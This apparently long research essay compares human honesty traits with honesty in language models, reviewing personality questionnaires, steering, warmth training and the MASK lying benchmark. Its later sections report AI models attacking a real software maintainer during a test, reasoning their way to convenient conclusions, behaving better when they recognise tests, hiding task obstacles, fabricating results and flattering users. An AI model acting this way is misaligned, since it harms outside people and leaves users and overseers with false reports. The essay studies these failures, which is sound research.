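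Some high scorers also lied in their own favour. In the American sample, an estimated 48 per cent of the highest-scoring tenth would deny getting a one and 46 per cent would deny getting a two, the two results that left them with the least. In the last British study, the estimate for a two was 37 per cent. High scorers also reported too many fours in all three studies and too many threes in the last one, and these two numbers divide the pot most evenly.

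They may therefore have wanted equal shares more than they wanted to repay trust, as Ścigała and colleagues acknowledge. A trustor who passed only £1 had kept £9, so a generous lie in that group would have widened the gap between the players. Either way, some of the highest scorers seem to have misreported a die roll when the honest result was very unequal, which is hard to reconcile with a strict commitment to the truth.

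### Kind words about a bad essay

Most prosocial lies in everyday life spare people's feelings and involve no money. Lupoli et al. (2017) studied such lies by having people read a poorly written essay and give the writer feedback. People who felt compassion for the writer gave more inflated feedback, partly because they cared more about preventing emotional harm.

In a later version of the task, participants first rate the essay for the researchers alone. They then read that the writer has recently lost a close cousin, and rate the essay again for the writer to see. Researchers count any rise in the ratings as a lie told out of kindness. This may overstate the lying, since participants who learn of the loss might sincerely decide that their first ratings were too harsh.

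Paul, Lee and Ashton (2022), in *Who tells prosocial lies?*, found that people high in Honesty-Humility told slightly more prosocial lies, with a correlation of .14, as did people high in HEXACO Agreeableness. Reinhardt, Mikesch and colleagues (2024), in *Close replication of Paul, Lee, and Ashton (2022)*, repeated the study with 324 people and found the same two links. Neither link remained when they put both traits into one model.

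That doesn't mean that neither trait matters. Suppose that both correlate at .14 with kind lying and at .35 with each other. By the formula for overlapping predictors, each then has a weight of

(.14 − .35 × .14) / (1 − .35²) = .10

In a sample of 324 people, chance typically shifts such a weight by about .06, so a real effect of .10 would often fail to reach significance. We can't tell from the joint model whether high scorers inflate their feedback because they dislike hurting people or because they also tend to be patient and lenient. But the simple link between Honesty-Humility and lying differs by task. High scorers lie clearly less than others in coin and die tasks, but as much as others or slightly more in the essay task.

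### Lies to a partner

Studies of lies between romantic partners test Honesty-Humility outside the laboratory, with a victim the liar knows well. The University of Kassel's *Research projects* describes a project by Nina Reinhardt and Marc-André Reinhard on whether the trait's link with cheating for money extends to such lies. In 2023, they reported a negative correlation between Honesty-Humility and dishonesty toward romantic partners.

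Reinhardt's (2023) dissertation, *An Investigation of the Lie-Telling Personality Type Within Different Social Contexts*, reports the same link for cheating at school and university. She concludes from her own studies and earlier research that the Big Five and Dark Triad traits don't help predict either kind of dishonesty once Honesty-Humility is in the model. Relationships, as well as traits, influence dishonesty. *Agentic and communal narcissism in predicting different types of lies* cites earlier research in which people who were less committed to their relationship, or less secure in it, deceived their partners more.

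Partners lie for different reasons, however. In a study described in the University of Copenhagen's *New research identifies the types of dishonesty that occur in a relationship*, Rachele Mazzini and her collaborators asked 656 Americans about a time they had been dishonest with a current or former partner. The main motives were to protect oneself and to protect the partner, or at least to claim to be protecting the partner. In a second study, 120 couples from five countries kept daily records for a week and reported dishonesty on fewer than 20 per cent of days. Mazzini did not relate these lies to Honesty-Humility.

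People high in Honesty-Humility could therefore lie to their partners less overall but still tell more kind lies. Suppose that low scorers tell six self-protective lies and two kind ones in a month, while high scorers tell three of each. High scorers then tell fewer lies in total, six instead of eight, but more kind ones. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to ask about the two motives separately, and preferably ask the partner as well, because people may prefer to remember a selfish lie as a considerate one.

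### Does the scale measure honesty?

If high scorers are willing to tell some lies, the reason may be a flaw in the questionnaire, because two of its four facets concern modesty and greed instead of deceit. Those facets help to predict cheating, but a modest person who cares little for money can still tell comforting lies every day.

Wheat and Furr (2022), in *Truth Beyond Measure*, asked people to judge what the Honesty-Humility items reveal about a person. Participants thought the items reflected other qualities more strongly than truthfulness, and reflected truthfulness less clearly than the items of a new questionnaire, the Truthful Communication Scale. This scale defines truthfulness as expressing one's beliefs accurately, even when that is uncomfortable. Its 15 items cover what people do, whether they think misleading others is wrong, whether they want others to know what they really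 believe, and whether they feel guilty after deceiving someone.

Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .48 in a sample from North Carolina, so they share only about 23 per cent of their variance. Psychologists also gave both questionnaires to 295 Americans, who then did the essay task. Kind lying correlated at .11 with Honesty-Humility and at −.07 with truthfulness. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. In a model that included both scores, people higher in Honesty-Humility told more kind lies, and people higher in truthfulness told fewer. Together, the two scores explained only 3.5 per cent of the variance in kind lying. Neither score predicted how truthful independent raters found the participants' written comments.

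The new scale did much better at predicting how truthful people said they were in daily life. In a three-week study, 181 people described their conversations up to twice a day. Truthfulness scores explained 27 per cent of the differences in their average reports, and Honesty-Humility added nothing. This comparison favours the truthfulness scale, because the daily questions closely resembled its items and people rated themselves on both, so anyone who overestimated their own candour would score high on both.

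*Uncovering the motivational core of Honesty-Humility* similarly distinguishes the goal of being honest from the goal of gaining by dishonesty. The two goals were only moderately opposed, so some people hold both or neither. Adding dishonest goals to existing trait questionnaires improved the prediction of cheating for money, while honest goals were more closely related to living authentically. A coin-toss task may therefore measure how much people want to gain by deceit more than how much they care about the truth.

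The objection is a good reason not to treat an Honesty-Humility score as a measure of truthfulness. It is a weaker argument against Honesty-Humility being a separate trait, because Lee and Ashton define the trait by a person's willingness to exploit others, and a scale that covers greed and self-importance fits that definition.

### When the truth would hurt

Wanting to be considerate does not always make people less truthful. In the three-week study, people said they were less truthful when they wanted to protect someone's feelings or avoid disapproval, but more truthful when they wanted to treat someone with respect or tell them something they needed to know. Telling a friend that her essay is bad may be the kinder choice if she is about to submit it. Such criticism is unlikely to be the kinder choice in the essay task, because the writer is a grieving stranger whom the participant will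 never meet.

Contact with the person who benefits from the lie may matter too. Thielmann points out that in the studies where a substantial number of high scorers lied for someone else's benefit, they were interacting with that person. In one study, they could cover up the dishonesty of another participant who was in the laboratory at the same time. In the charity and poverty experiments, they had no contact with whoever received the money.

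But unlike in those experiments, the trustee in the lying-trust game has a partner, and her lie takes nothing from the researchers. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers could let participants lie to give a complete stranger money from their own earnings. If high scorers still told the truth, they would seem to care about truthfulness for its own sake, at least when no relationship is at stake. If they lied at least as often as other people, their honesty in the coin and die tasks would look more like a refusal to take what isn't theirs.

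## How could one tell whether a language model has a separate honesty trait?

In people, Honesty-Humility predicts cheating better than Agreeableness, Extraversion or a general factor of personality does. This finding doesn't show that honesty is separate from warmth or helpfulness in a language model, because a factor like Honesty-Humility describes how people differ from one another and may not describe how models differ.

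Honesty in a model is also narrower than Honesty-Humility in people. A model is honest if it doesn't assert what it represents internally as false and doesn't hide what the user needs to know. Modesty and indifference to luxury, which make up half of Honesty-Humility, have little bearing on this. An honest model can still be inaccurate, because it can repeat a mistake from its training text without representing it as false.

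### What has to vary

Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more. So a correlation across people doesn't show how two qualities are linked within one person, and it is even weaker evidence about a machine. Researchers looking for an honesty factor in models must first decide what to compare.

- Different models. Researchers can check whether the models that lie least are also the warmest. But suppose one company trains all its models to be warm and honest, and another company trains for neither. Warmth and honesty will then go together across their models, even if training for one has no effect on the other.
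- Personas. Researchers can have one model play hundreds of characters. If the dishonest characters are also cold, the model may only have learned from its training text what people expect dishonest characters to be like.
- Situations. The same model may be honest when it gives advice but less honest when it has a task to finish. Researchers can check whether its warmth changes in the same way.
- Training stages. Researchers can compare a model before and after they train it to be warmer, for example, and see whether its honesty changes too.

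The comparison of training stages is the most useful here because only it shows what happens to honesty when something else about the model changes. Most research has instead given models questionnaires written for people.

### HEXACO scores of models

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, told seven models to pretend to be human and gave them the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in 2022 and the others in 2024, so all seven are now old. The last column of the table shows how well each model's Honesty-Humility answers agreed between the two sessions, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below .50 is poor.

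| | Honesty-Humility (1–5) | HEXACO Agreeableness (1–5) | Agreement between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3.30 | 2.78 | |
| GPT-3 | 4.91 | 4.47 | .00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.91 | 3.35 | .78 |
| GPT-4 | 3.85 | 4.07 | .01 |
| GPT-4o | 4.54 | 3.69 | .70 |
| Gemini | 4.16 | 4.22 | .04 |
| Llama 3 | 4.57 | 4.07 | .87 |
| Mixtral | 4.47 | 4.00 | .22 |

All seven models scored above the human average on both traits, but only three gave reasonably stable answers about Honesty-Humility. GPT-4's score changed by about 0.9 points in five days, more than the standard deviation among people (0.74). GPT-3's zero on the agreement measure is misleading, because the measure is unreliable when nearly every answer is the same. Its averages in the two sessions were about 4.8 and 5.0.

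To show that Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness belong together, the models that score highest on one would also need to score highest on the other. High averages on both traits aren't enough. In the table, the correlation between the two columns is about .51, but with only seven models the plausible range runs from about −.4 to .9, which includes a moderate negative relationship, no relationship and a strong positive one.

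Mixtral's answers don't fit the human pattern. It scored well above the human average on Honesty-Humility but also on Machiavellianism (3.89, compared with 3.15), although the two traits are strongly negatively correlated in people. Its Honesty-Humility answers were unstable, so this mismatch may mean little.

Models may also choose whichever answer sounds best. Bodroža and colleagues found that models mostly had average scores on a scale of communal impression management, which covers claims to be cooperative and dutiful, and concluded that the models' prosocial answers were not strongly biased. But such scales measure self-flattery poorly even in people. A 2024 study by Salecha and others, cited in *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that models favoured desirable answers on Big Five questionnaires.

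Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that the factors found in people may not exist in models. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg reported in 2025 that models' answers to questionnaires such as HEXACO often don't group into the same factors as people's answers. Müller and Sütterlin had people rate models with adjectives and found five factors that differed from the Big Five. Another team, however, recovered something like the Big Five from the probabilities that a model assigned to personality adjectives. But this may only reflect which words tend to appear together in the model's training text, not how the model behaves.

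### Choices in 3,200 scenarios

Liu and colleagues therefore tested what models choose to do. They wrote 3,200 scenarios, 160 for each of 20 patterns of behaviour. The patterns came from five questionnaires and included the four Honesty-Humility facets, organisation, obedience and financial risk-taking.

Each scenario offers two options, with a reason to choose each. In one scenario about sincerity, you need a recommendation letter from a professor, who shows you a weak draft of a paper. You can praise it lavishly to win her support or give honest, respectful feedback. A quarter of the scenarios are about what the model itself would do. In the others, the model has to advise someone on everyday life, recommend a way to do a task, or carry out a task.

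Liu and colleagues also gave the models the original questionnaires and put both sets of results on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, a model's questionnaire score for a pattern differed from its score in the scenarios by 22.7 points. In a fifth of cases, the gap was at least 40 points. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, at 47.5 points. The models often described themselves as more impulsive on this pattern than they were in the scenarios, so self-flattery can't explain the whole gap.

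Part of the gap between a model's questionnaire and scenario scores may come from the scoring. A model that gives the second-most honest answer to every questionnaire item scores 75. If it then takes the honest option in every scenario, it scores 100 on those, 25 points higher, although it has not contradicted itself. People's self-descriptions don't closely match their behaviour either. Liu and colleagues cite a review in which the two typically correlated at between 0 and .20.

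The models' choices were consistent within each type of scenario. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios for each pattern in half, a model's profile across the 20 patterns was nearly the same in both halves, with an average correlation of .93. The average correlation between types of scenario was lower, at .76, and the correlation between what models chose for themselves and what they did in tasks was only .63. A model that chooses honestly in one setting may therefore be less honest in another.

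The scenarios were meant to offer two equally sensible options, so that a model couldn't just pick the nicer one. This works reasonably well for greed avoidance, where a taste for luxury harms nobody, but less well for fairness, where the alternative to the fair option is to keep money or take credit that belongs to someone else. Before steering, the seven models in the main steering experiment chose the riskier or less honest option only 21.3 per cent of the time across all 20 patterns.

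The order of the options is another problem. The riskier or less honest option was always labelled A, so a model with a habit of answering B would look honest, careful and organised. Researchers could mistake that habit for a general factor of good character. Swapping the labels in half the scenarios would remove the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one further trained on good medical data and the other on bad, to see whether such training changes a model's choices. The average gap of 22.7 points combines all the models and patterns, so one cannot tell from it how bad medical training affected the four Honesty-Humility facets or how large the gap was for them.

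### Calling an attack harmful and then attacking

A model can also answer a question correctly and then act against its own answer. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

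Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

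After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of its task. Yet it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, since the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

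This is strong evidence against relying on questionnaires, because a model that correctly describes an act as harmful may still carry it out. It is weaker evidence that the models lied, since they may have answered the question as well as they could and then reasoned differently during the task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacks included any written reasoning about real-world harm.

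Mythos 5 also often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning makes dishonesty harder to measure, because a model that has reached a convenient false conclusion can repeat it without saying anything it represents as false.

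Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, just as people score higher on Honesty-Humility when applying for a job. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked in the replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that researchers might be testing its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether it is better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Their experiments covered only hacking tasks, so the mismatch may be smaller or larger on other tasks.

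### Changing one disposition at a time

Researchers can change one disposition in a model and see what else changes, which they can't do with people. For instance, they can train a model on examples of warm replies and then measure its warmth, helpfulness, honesty and malice. They can then do the same for each of the other dispositions, starting from the original model each time.

In each cell of the table, the first entry is the prediction if the four dispositions are separate, and the second is the prediction if they all reflect one general factor.

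| What researchers increase | Warmth | Helpfulness | Honesty | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Rises / rises | No change / rises | No change / rises | No change / falls |
| Helpfulness | No change / rises | Rises / rises | No change / rises | No change / falls |
| Honesty | No change / rises | No change / rises | Rises / rises | No change / falls |
| General malice | No change / falls | No change / falls | No change / falls | Rises / rises |

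Researchers should measure the model's behaviour rather than its descriptions of itself. People who don't know how the researchers trained the model could rate the warmth of its replies. Researchers could measure helpfulness by the share of tasks the model completes, and malice by how often it harms others for gain in a simulation.

To measure a model's honesty, researchers first ask a question in neutral conditions to see how the model answers when it has no reason to lie. They then ask it again when a false answer would please the user or help to finish a task. Training that makes a model less knowledgeable will produce more mistakes in both conditions, but training that makes it less honest should mainly increase false answers in the second.

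If there is a general factor, each kind of training should also change dispositions in proportion to their loadings on that factor, as with the HEXACO traits and cheating. Suppose helpfulness training raises warmth by 0.4 standard deviations and honesty by 0.2. If a single factor produces both changes, honesty depends on it half as strongly as warmth does, so malice training that lowers warmth by 0.6 should lower honesty by 0.3. A fall in honesty of 0.9, or no fall at all, would count against a single factor.

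The results could also fall between the two predictions. Malice training might lower honesty while warmth training leaves it unchanged, much as low Honesty-Humility in people goes with callousness but not with shyness. Warmth training might even lower honesty, which would be evidence against a general factor but would also mean that developers can't adjust warmth and honesty independently, at least with that method.

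Any further training can change a model's behavior, so researchers also need a comparison version with the same amount of training on neutral examples. They should repeat the test on several models and with different training examples. Examples of warm replies may also contain flattery, so a drop in honesty could come from the model learning to flatter rather than from it becoming warmer.

Researchers have run parts of this test by training models to be warmer, and by studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly more broadly.

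### A partial test by steering

Liu and colleagues used a quicker method called steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without further training. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. For each pattern, the researchers took 40 pairs of short rationales, with one rationale in each pair for each way of acting. They calculated the difference between the activations for the two rationales in each pair, then averaged these differences to get a direction. Adding some of this direction to the model's activations pushes it towards one kind of choice, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the other.

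Across seven models, steering in one direction raised the share of riskier or less honest choices from 21.3 to 82.7 per cent on average. Steering in the other direction lowered it to 9.6 per cent.

Liu and colleagues compared the directions for different patterns in Llama-3.1-8B using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Fairness and greed avoidance are both facets of Honesty-Humility, but the cosine between them was only 0.02. Sincerity was closer to seeking social approval (0.54) than any two Honesty-Humility facets were to each other. Flattering someone for gain and going along with people to be liked may involve similar processes in this model. Given these figures, Honesty-Humility may not be a single trait in the model, even if honesty is.

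But steering the model with one pattern's direction also changed its choices in scenarios measuring another pattern, even when the two directions were nearly unrelated. When Liu and colleagues used the direction for the pattern they were measuring, the share of riskier choices differed by 77.9 percentage points between the two extremes. With a nearly unrelated direction from another pattern, the difference was 42.8 points. Random directions of the same strength produced an average difference of 9.1 points.

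The model's explanations suggest that there isn't a general factor, although its choices alone seem to give some support for one. In one scenario, a direction for disorganisation led the model to leave its recipes scattered, which it explained by saying it disliked too much structure. A direction for thrill-seeking led to the same choice, but the model described the search for recipes as an adventure. A test that counts only choices would therefore make two different dispositions look like one.

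A model can also act differently from its stated choice. In the scenario with the professor, Liu and colleagues tried a direction based on the wording of final answers instead of the rationales behind them. The model said it would give honest feedback, then called the professor a genius and praised the weak paper as groundbreaking. The scoring would count this as a sincere choice, so researchers measuring honesty also need to check what the model writes after it chooses.

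## Does making a model warmer or more helpful make it more honest?

If warmth, helpfulness and honesty reflect one general factor, training a model to be warmer should also make it more honest. But when researchers trained five models to be warmer, the models made more mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong. Whether they also became less honest depends on how honesty is defined.

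### Four things called honesty

Suppose a user asks a model to add up last year's sales from a folder of files. People might call the model honest for any of four reasons.

- It is accurate, so the total is right. A model that misreads a figure and reports the wrong total has made a mistake, but it hasn't lied.
- It doesn't assert what it represents as false. A model would be lying if it had worked out that sales fell but told a hopeful user that they rose.
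- It admits ignorance. If the files don't settle the answer, it says so instead of guessing.
- It discloses failures. If one file was missing, it mentions this. A reply that leaves it out can mislead the user even if every sentence in it is true.

Honesty, as defined earlier, includes disclosing failures and not lying, but it doesn't include accuracy. Admitting ignorance is a borderline case. A guess isn't a lie, because the model doesn't internally represent a different answer as true. But if the model has some sign that it is guessing and still sounds certain, it withholds something the user needs to know.

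### Training five models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama on ChatGPT replies rewritten in a warmer style. The 3,667 replies came from 1,617 real conversations with people, and GPT-4o rewrote them.

According to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o's instructions for rewriting were to keep every fact unchanged but write like the user's closest friend, with empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. Human raters confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

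The original and warm versions then answered questions with known answers. The originals got 4 to 35 per cent wrong, depending on the model and the test. Warmth training raised the error rate on every test.

| Test | Questions | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
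| Trivia | 500 | 4.9 |

After controlling for the model and the test, the researchers estimated that warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. It multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5, so a model that was wrong 20 per cent of the time would be wrong about 28 per cent of the time after the training. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

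### Sad users and false beliefs

Because people often tell chatbots how they feel or what they believe, Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence or two expressing such feelings or beliefs to the same questions. In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model responds with sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

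| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. They can also be evasive without quite agreeing. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) describes a warm model that was asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a myth, but the warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

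The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grows from 7.4 to 11 percentage points when users state a false belief, but part of this growth may be arithmetic. False beliefs made the original models less accurate too, and the same change in odds produces a larger change in percentage points when errors are more common. Suppose a false belief raises the original model's error rate from 20 to 35 per cent. Multiplying the odds of an error by 1.5 would then add about 10 points instead of 7, even if warm models were no more sensitive to users' beliefs than the originals.

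The study scored answers against the truth, not against what the models represented as true, so it measured accuracy and sycophancy rather than lying. Much of the increase in errors also appeared on plain questions, where a model had no user to please. But lost knowledge does not fully explain the errors, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a test of mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the general knowledge test. Some of the warm models' wrong answers may therefore contradict what they would have said in another setting. To find out how many, researchers would have to compare each warm model's answers to the same questions with and without the user's false belief.

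### Would any retraining do the same harm?

To test whether warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, brief and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold versions made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of comparisons.

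This is good evidence that retraining alone doesn't explain the result. The evidence is a little weaker for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for its cold training than for its warm training, so each example changed the model less. For the other two models, they used the same settings for warm and cold training. The cold replies may also have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, since a direct style leaves less room for evasion.

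The researchers ruled out two other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but the rise in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training hadn't weakened their safeguards in general.

Instructing three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, also reduced accuracy. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training, but it reached 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs.

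Accuracy and resistance to sycophancy fell after warm training and didn't fall consistently after cold training. This doesn't fit a general factor, which would predict that warm training improves a model's other good qualities and cold training harms them. The results don't fit complete independence between warmth and honesty either, because warmth training did change how the models answered. They look more like a conflict between being warm and being honest, like the one people face when they judge a bad essay by a grieving writer.

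### Catching a model in a lie

To show that a model lied, researchers need to know what it represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this with 1,500 human-written examples. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.

Each example concerns one checkable statement, such as what the poverty rate in the United States was in 2020. The researchers first give the model a reason to misstate it. They then ask about it neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no statements, add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief. A second model reads off the value in each answer, and a program compares them. Writing S for the statement under pressure, B for the belief and T for the truth:

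- the model lies if S ≠ B;
- the model is inaccurate if B ≠ T.

A model that wrongly believes the rate was 9 per cent, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. If it believes the correct figure of 11.4 per cent but reports 5 per cent, it is lying despite having an accurate belief.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure in MASK. Three are requests for disinformation, for made-up statistics, and for the rest of a draft that already contains falsehoods. The fourth gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. The fifth puts the model in a situation where a well-known fact is inconvenient, and the sixth tests whether it will stand by an earlier falsehood.

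Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often (63 per cent of examples) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (27 per cent), with GPT-4o at 45 per cent. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current ones.

The method seems to detect real contradictions. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been truthful, its reply matched the benchmark's classification in 84 per cent of cases. But MASK doesn't cover misleading omissions, and its examples suggest an intention to deceive without testing for one. A high lie rate can also reflect a model's willingness to help its user deceive others, for example by writing a false press release on request, which is not quite the same as deceiving the user.

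In many of MASK's examples, the model lies by doing what it was asked to do. If helpfulness means carrying out requests, MASK is designed to put it in conflict with honesty. A model that became more obedient but was otherwise unchanged would lie more.

### Larger models knew more but lied no less

Training larger models on more data takes more computing power and usually makes them more capable. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the ranking by computing power closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of .87. The correlation between computing power and honesty was −.60, so models trained with more computing power tended to lie more.

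With 27 models, the plausible range for that second correlation runs from about −.3 to −.8, and models from the same company aren't independent of one another. The scoring may also explain part of the correlation. A model with no consistent belief about a statement can't be scored as lying about it, and smaller models had consistent beliefs less often. If a small model has beliefs about 50 of 100 statements and a large one about 90, and both lie about 40 per cent of those, the small model tells 20 lies and the large one 36, even though they lie at the same rate.

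The safer conclusion is that the larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which is a reason not to treat a high score on a test of facts as evidence of honesty.

Ren and colleagues also had models choose between outcomes, some of which were honest or dishonest acts, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. These acts resemble the Fairness items in the Honesty-Humility questionnaire. Models that more strongly preferred the honest acts lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −.52 in the weaker of two analyses. A stated preference for honesty therefore seems to carry over to some extent into conduct. But this compares different models, and a company that trains for honesty may improve both a model's preferences and its conduct.

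### Guessing is not lying

A model that is eager to help may answer questions when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, blames the usual way of grading for this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess with probability q of being right earns on average

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

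which is positive only if q is above one half. The firm's AA-Omniscience test penalises wrong answers, so that a model can gain by admitting ignorance.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test to calculate what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. A model that always guesses when it doesn't know the answer has a rate of 100 per cent. In November 2025, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

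But a high hallucination rate isn't evidence of lying, because a wrong answer may be the model's best guess. The rate also doesn't show how many false answers a user will get, because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and half of the rest incorrectly gives 20 wrong answers. A model that answers only 10 correctly and 30 per cent of the rest incorrectly has a lower hallucination rate but gives 27 wrong answers.

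A model also doesn't need to know much to admit ignorance. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a later set of results, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate (1 per cent), while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (67 per cent).

### Silence about what went wrong

Models increasingly work alone on long tasks, and their users may see little more than a final report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two new models of this kind took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes its safety tests, has a separate page on "blocker deception".

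The models therefore improved in one kind of good conduct and got worse in another, whereas a single factor would have moved both in the same direction. The comparison is only suggestive, because successive models differ in many ways and nobody outside the company knows which change in training caused which result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models did about as well as the old one on most of the other alignment tests.

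Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with", so the omissions didn't come with an especially charming manner. A less agreeable manner evidently doesn't guarantee frankness, even though training models to be colder didn't reduce their accuracy in the Oxford experiment.

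A strong drive to finish the task may be a more likely cause. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes made up research results or took actions its users would have objected to. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, serious misbehaviour of this sort happened in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks, far more often than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI blamed it partly on "overeagerness to complete the task". A made-up result looks more like a finished task than an honest report of failure does, so developers who reward models for seeming to succeed may encourage this kind of dishonesty while trying to make the models more helpful.

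Training models on users' ratings can have a similar effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training made models less accurate, though they seemed more helpful, because they learned to put users' satisfaction ahead of the truth. They also note that OpenAI withdrew a new personality for GPT-4o over concerns about sycophancy.

### Training for honesty directly

Developers can also try to increase honesty itself and see what else changes. Ren and colleagues tried two methods on Llama-2 models, which were already old and fairly weak. The simpler method was to tell the model at the start of the conversation to be honest and truthful.

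The other method changed the model. The researchers ran the same text through it with an instruction to be honest and again with an instruction to be dishonest, then calculated the difference in its internal activations. They trained a small set of extra weights to shift the activations in the honest direction, so that the effect would last without the instruction.

| Model | Rise in honesty score from the instruction (points) | Rise from the extra weights (points) |
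|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.8 | 13.1 |

Both methods helped, but neither stopped the lying. Similarly, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, kept silent about obstacles much less often after the company added instructions. If a sentence or two of instructions can make a model more honest, some of its dishonesty probably comes from how it weighs competing aims rather than from an inability to report the truth.

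The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, including those where it evades the question, so it can't show whether the model became less helpful as it made these gains. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 examples, evades in 30 and tells the truth in 30. If training turns 10 of the lies into evasions, the score rises from 60 to 70, but the user gets no more truthful answers than before. Researchers should report truthful answers and evasions separately, and also check how well the model does ordinary tasks that give it no reason to lie.

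An honest model can't be fully obedient, because it has to refuse requests to deceive people. This makes it less helpful only if helpfulness includes assisting with deception. It would be a more serious problem if honesty made the model less helpful in ordinary work, since developers might then have a commercial reason to accept some dishonesty.

### Can warmth and honesty be trained together?

A developer could reply that the Oxford experiment used crude training. GPT-4o rewrote the training replies to validate users' feelings, and it may have softened some corrections despite its instructions. The researchers compared only a random sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If a few hundred of the others had become vaguer or more flattering, the models could have learned flattery along with warmth.

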